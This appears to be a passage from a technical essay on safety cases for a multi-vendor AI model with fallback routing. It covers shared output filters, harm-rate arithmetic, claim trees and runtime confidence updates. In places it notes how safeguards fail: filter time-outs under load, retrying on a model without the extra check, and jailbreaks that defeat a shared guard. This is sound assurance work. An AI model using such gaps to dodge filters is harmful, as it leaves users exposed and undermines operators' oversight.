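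Two published versions of the conditions differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires benchmarks of both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. The PDF of 10 July 2025 doesn't specify this, but its third condition also mentions differences in architecture and in affordances, such as access to tools. Affordances matter for routing because switching models can also change which tools are available.

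The definitions in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suit fallback better than a model's public name does. In comparisons, "model" means a single version, and a change in tools or safeguards alone can make a new version. A developer would therefore have to compare a particular version of Opus 4.8, including its filters, to a particular version of Fable. The code also allows one report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, which seems a natural choice for Fable and its fallbacks.

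An operator shouldn't rely on the provision for everything, though. The code specifies the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so passing its comparison is little evidence that a model won't delete files or give bad medical advice. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A fallback model could answer many flagged requests in that time, but an operator can remove it from the allow-list the same day.

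The provision is also written for developers. An operator that rents models from vendors A and B can use the same reasoning but usually can't see enough of either model to satisfy the code's conditions.

### Putting a guard around every model

If one filter checks every model's answers, the choice of model seems unimportant. OpenAI took this approach with its two-stage biology monitor, which covered both gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. For this to work, the filter has to check every answer before the user sees it and recognise harm in each model's way of writing.

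Let *h* be the share of a model's answers that are seriously harmful before filtering, *t* the share of answers that skip the filter, and *m* the share of harmful answers that the filter misses when it runs. If answers skip the filter regardless of their content, the share of harmful answers that reach users is

$$h\,[\,t + (1-t)\,m\,].$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the large model's answers are harmful, and the filter, which the operator tuned on that model, checks every answer and misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Users then receive harmful answers 0.01 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of vendor B's answers are harmful and the filter misses a tenth of those, the rate is 0.2 per cent, twice the limit used above. If the filter instead caught every harmful answer it checked but timed out on 5 per cent of vendor B's answers, the rate would still reach the limit of 0.1 per cent.

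Time-outs are also likely to increase during a failover. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system near its resource limits may cut the context short or switch off a verifier. During an outage at vendor A, the assistant could run short of capacity just as vendor B's model takes over. Spare computing capacity is therefore part of the evidence for the guard, and the operator should test the filter under the load of a full failover.

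The guard argument fails when Codex offers to retry a request on GPT-5.6 Luna, because Luna doesn't use the additional check that just stopped the answer.

Guards also become less effective as people find ways past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the discovery of clever jailbreaks as a reason to revise the case. Sharing one guard among ten configurations has a drawback here, because a jailbreak that gets past the guard may work with every model behind it.

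### Weighting each configuration by its use

An operator can sometimes argue that a configuration answers so rarely that its behaviour hardly matters. In the Sonnet 4 incident, for example, fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI went to the wrong servers. Even if every one of those answers had been seriously harmful, they would have added less than 0.0004 percentage points to the product's harm rate, so the operator wouldn't need to know anything else about the servers.

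This requires each configuration's share to be reliably measured and roughly constant. Neither condition held on Anthropic's platform, where a routine load-balancing change helped raise the misrouted share from 0.8 to 16 per cent.

An outage causes a more complete shift, because the backup answers everyone for as long as the outage lasts. Suppose the main model has a harm rate of 0.02 per cent and gives 99.5 per cent of the year's answers, while the backup gives the rest at a harm rate of 2 per cent. The average for the year is about 0.03 per cent, which is within a limit of 0.1 per cent, but the rate during the outage is 20 times the limit. An operator that uses exposure weights should therefore apply the limit to each hour as well as to the year.

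Conversations that switch at the same time can also interfere with one another. When Pandey and Singh ran 100 conversations at once, retries at fixed intervals overwhelmed a backup with a strict rate limit and locked it out permanently. Simultaneous failovers also corrupted data that the proxy shared between conversations. Increasing the delay after each retry, with some randomness, fixed the lockout. A test that fails over one conversation at a time would have missed both problems. A lockout also sends traffic to the third model on the list, which was expected to receive almost none.

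Ordinary monitoring may not supply the weights. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, notes that monitors usually report whether a system has broken a constraint and can't account for how often each situation occurs. An AI operator can fill this gap quite easily by recording which configuration produced each answer.

### A claim tree for the example assistant

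Abbas and colleagues argue for assessing the deployment policy, meaning the rules that decide when a system calls a larger model, checks an answer or declines. They treat a router as a safety policy because it determines how much competence and oversight each request gets. Their framework also sets a maximum probability for each kind of severe harm, which the operator can't exceed to cut costs. These maximums apply to a stated mix of requests and conditions, so an operator should set separate ones for outages, when the probability of harm could exceed the maximum even if the yearly average doesn't.

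The example assistant has ten configurations, five of which deliver answers without the filter. The operator can first remove those five by returning an error when the filter check is late. The operator can also keep each conversation on one endpoint. If that endpoint goes down, the assistant explains the problem and offers a new conversation. With both changes, only five sequences of configurations remain, however long the conversation is.

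The top claim could be that in every configuration that can answer, including those used during an outage, fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests get a seriously harmful answer, and attackers get no more dangerous help than they would get from vendor A's large model behind the same filter. It divides into the following claims.

| Claim | Argument | Runtime records | Events that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
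| 1. The design allows only five configurations, all with the filter | Restriction | Model, version, host, settings and filter result for each answer | Any change to the gateway |
| 2. Faults send at most one answer in 10,000 outside those five | Exposure | Mismatches between the records and the routing rules | Two mismatches in any 10,000 answers |
| 3. No conversation moves between endpoints | Restriction | The endpoint for each turn | Two endpoints in one conversation |
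| 4. In each configuration, fewer than 0.09% of ordinary requests get a seriously harmful answer | Testing | Complaints, confirmed harm and regular repeats of stored tests | A new model version, prompt, tool or host setting, or a confirmed case of serious harm |
| 5. The other two models have no greater dangerous abilities than the large one | Comparison | The versions in use, and vendors' notices | A new version, or new doubts about vendor A's assessment |
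| 6. The filter works as well on the other two models' answers to attackers as on the large model's | Guard | Filter results and time-outs for each model | A new jailbreak, a filter update or a rise in time-outs |

Claims 2 and 4 share the 0.1 per cent limit. Even if every misrouted answer were harmful, faults would contribute 0.01 per cent, which leaves 0.09 per cent for the five permitted configurations. To support claim 4 with joint 95 per cent confidence, the operator needs 5,115 failure-free trials of each configuration, or 25,575 in all. That is less than half the number needed for the original ten configurations. Each trial can be a whole conversation because no conversation changes endpoint.

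Claims 1 and 3 depend only on software the operator controls, so they should be the easiest to support. Claim 5 may be the hardest. The operator can compare the vendors' published test results, but A and B may have used different tests, and the operator probably can't turn off the vendors' safeguards to run its own tests. It also needs evidence from attacks on each endpoint, because a less capable model may still refuse less often. If the evidence isn't good enough, the operator should drop vendor B's model for the risky subjects or altogether.

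Under this design, a user who begins with "hello" may get the small model and have to start a new conversation to reach the large one. The operator could let conversations move from the small model to the large one, but would then have to test that sequence as well.

### Updating the case while the product runs

The records in the table are useful only if somebody compares them with the claims. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for this comparison. The company that owns an AI product often depends on another company's model, which can change without notice, so nobody can freeze the assessed configuration the way an aircraft maker freezes its software.

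*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking each monitor's output to the part of the safety case it concerns, so that events during operation can automatically strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how the numbers could work. They attach safety performance indicators to claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts against the claim. If there are *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against, then belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u* are

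$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

They tried the method on a simulated car that has to detect traffic cones. In tests before deployment the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty.

Simply adding new observations to these counts would make the case slow to react to a violation. After 3,000 good observations, belief is 0.9993, and one violation lowers it only to 0.9990. Herd and colleagues therefore add a rule that moves belief directly to disbelief when a violation occurs. The result is no longer an exact probability, but it makes a recent failure hard to overlook.

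For the assistant, this method would work better when applied to routes than to harm. The simulation contained the true position of every cone, but an operator seldom knows which answers harmed somebody, though it can know which model and host produced each one. The method also assumes that successive periods of observation are independent, and an outage lasting hours violates this assumption.

The rule that confidence grows while nothing goes wrong is risky if the monitor measures the wrong thing. In August 2025, an indicator based on failed requests would have missed Sonnet 4's misrouting because the misrouted requests still got answers. Confidence would have risen for weeks while the fault continued. Before letting an indicator raise confidence, an operator should cause the relevant fault on purpose and check that the indicator responds.

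Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance what would reopen the safety case. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires them to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of these conditions occurs, or after a material change such as new tools, more computation for each answer or a different integration into products. They must also update it after serious incidents and near misses, even if these involve a similar model. If a developer makes a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

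A new routing rule could well count as a different integration. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show why the list should include more than new models. InfoQ reports that the three changes responsible did not alter the model's weights, and that Anthropic had resolved them all by 20 April. A safety case that is reviewed only when the model changes would not have been reviewed during those six weeks.

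### The objection that the case is never finished

A case that changes this often may take more work than it is worth. Lee and colleagues want developers to regenerate claims and evidence as the system evolves, so the work has no natural end. Reviewers could also complain that they can't approve an argument that may be different next week. The rules for revising the case are also immature. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that researchers still have to develop principled ways to revise claims using evidence from operation.

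If each of the assistant's five configurations changes once a month and needs a full retest each time, the operator has to run 60 × 5,115 = 306,900 trials a year. Retesting all five after every change would take about 1.5 million. The operator can avoid those extra trials by tracing each change to the claims it affects, as Murphy and colleagues do for product families.

The operator can address the complaint about approval by publishing dated versions of the case, each with a fixed list of configurations and an expiry date. A reviewer approves one version. When a configuration changes or its evidence expires, the software stops using it until a new version covers it, and keeps using the others. This can still fail if a vendor changes a model without notice, so the operator also needs to compare new answers regularly with stored ones.

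A case that the operator completes once and never updates would need far fewer trials, but within a month all five configurations it describes could have changed. If the operator can't run enough trials for regular retests, it can shorten the list of configurations. If each configuration changes once a month, 100,000 trials a year would keep two configurations up to date at the same limit and joint confidence, but not three.
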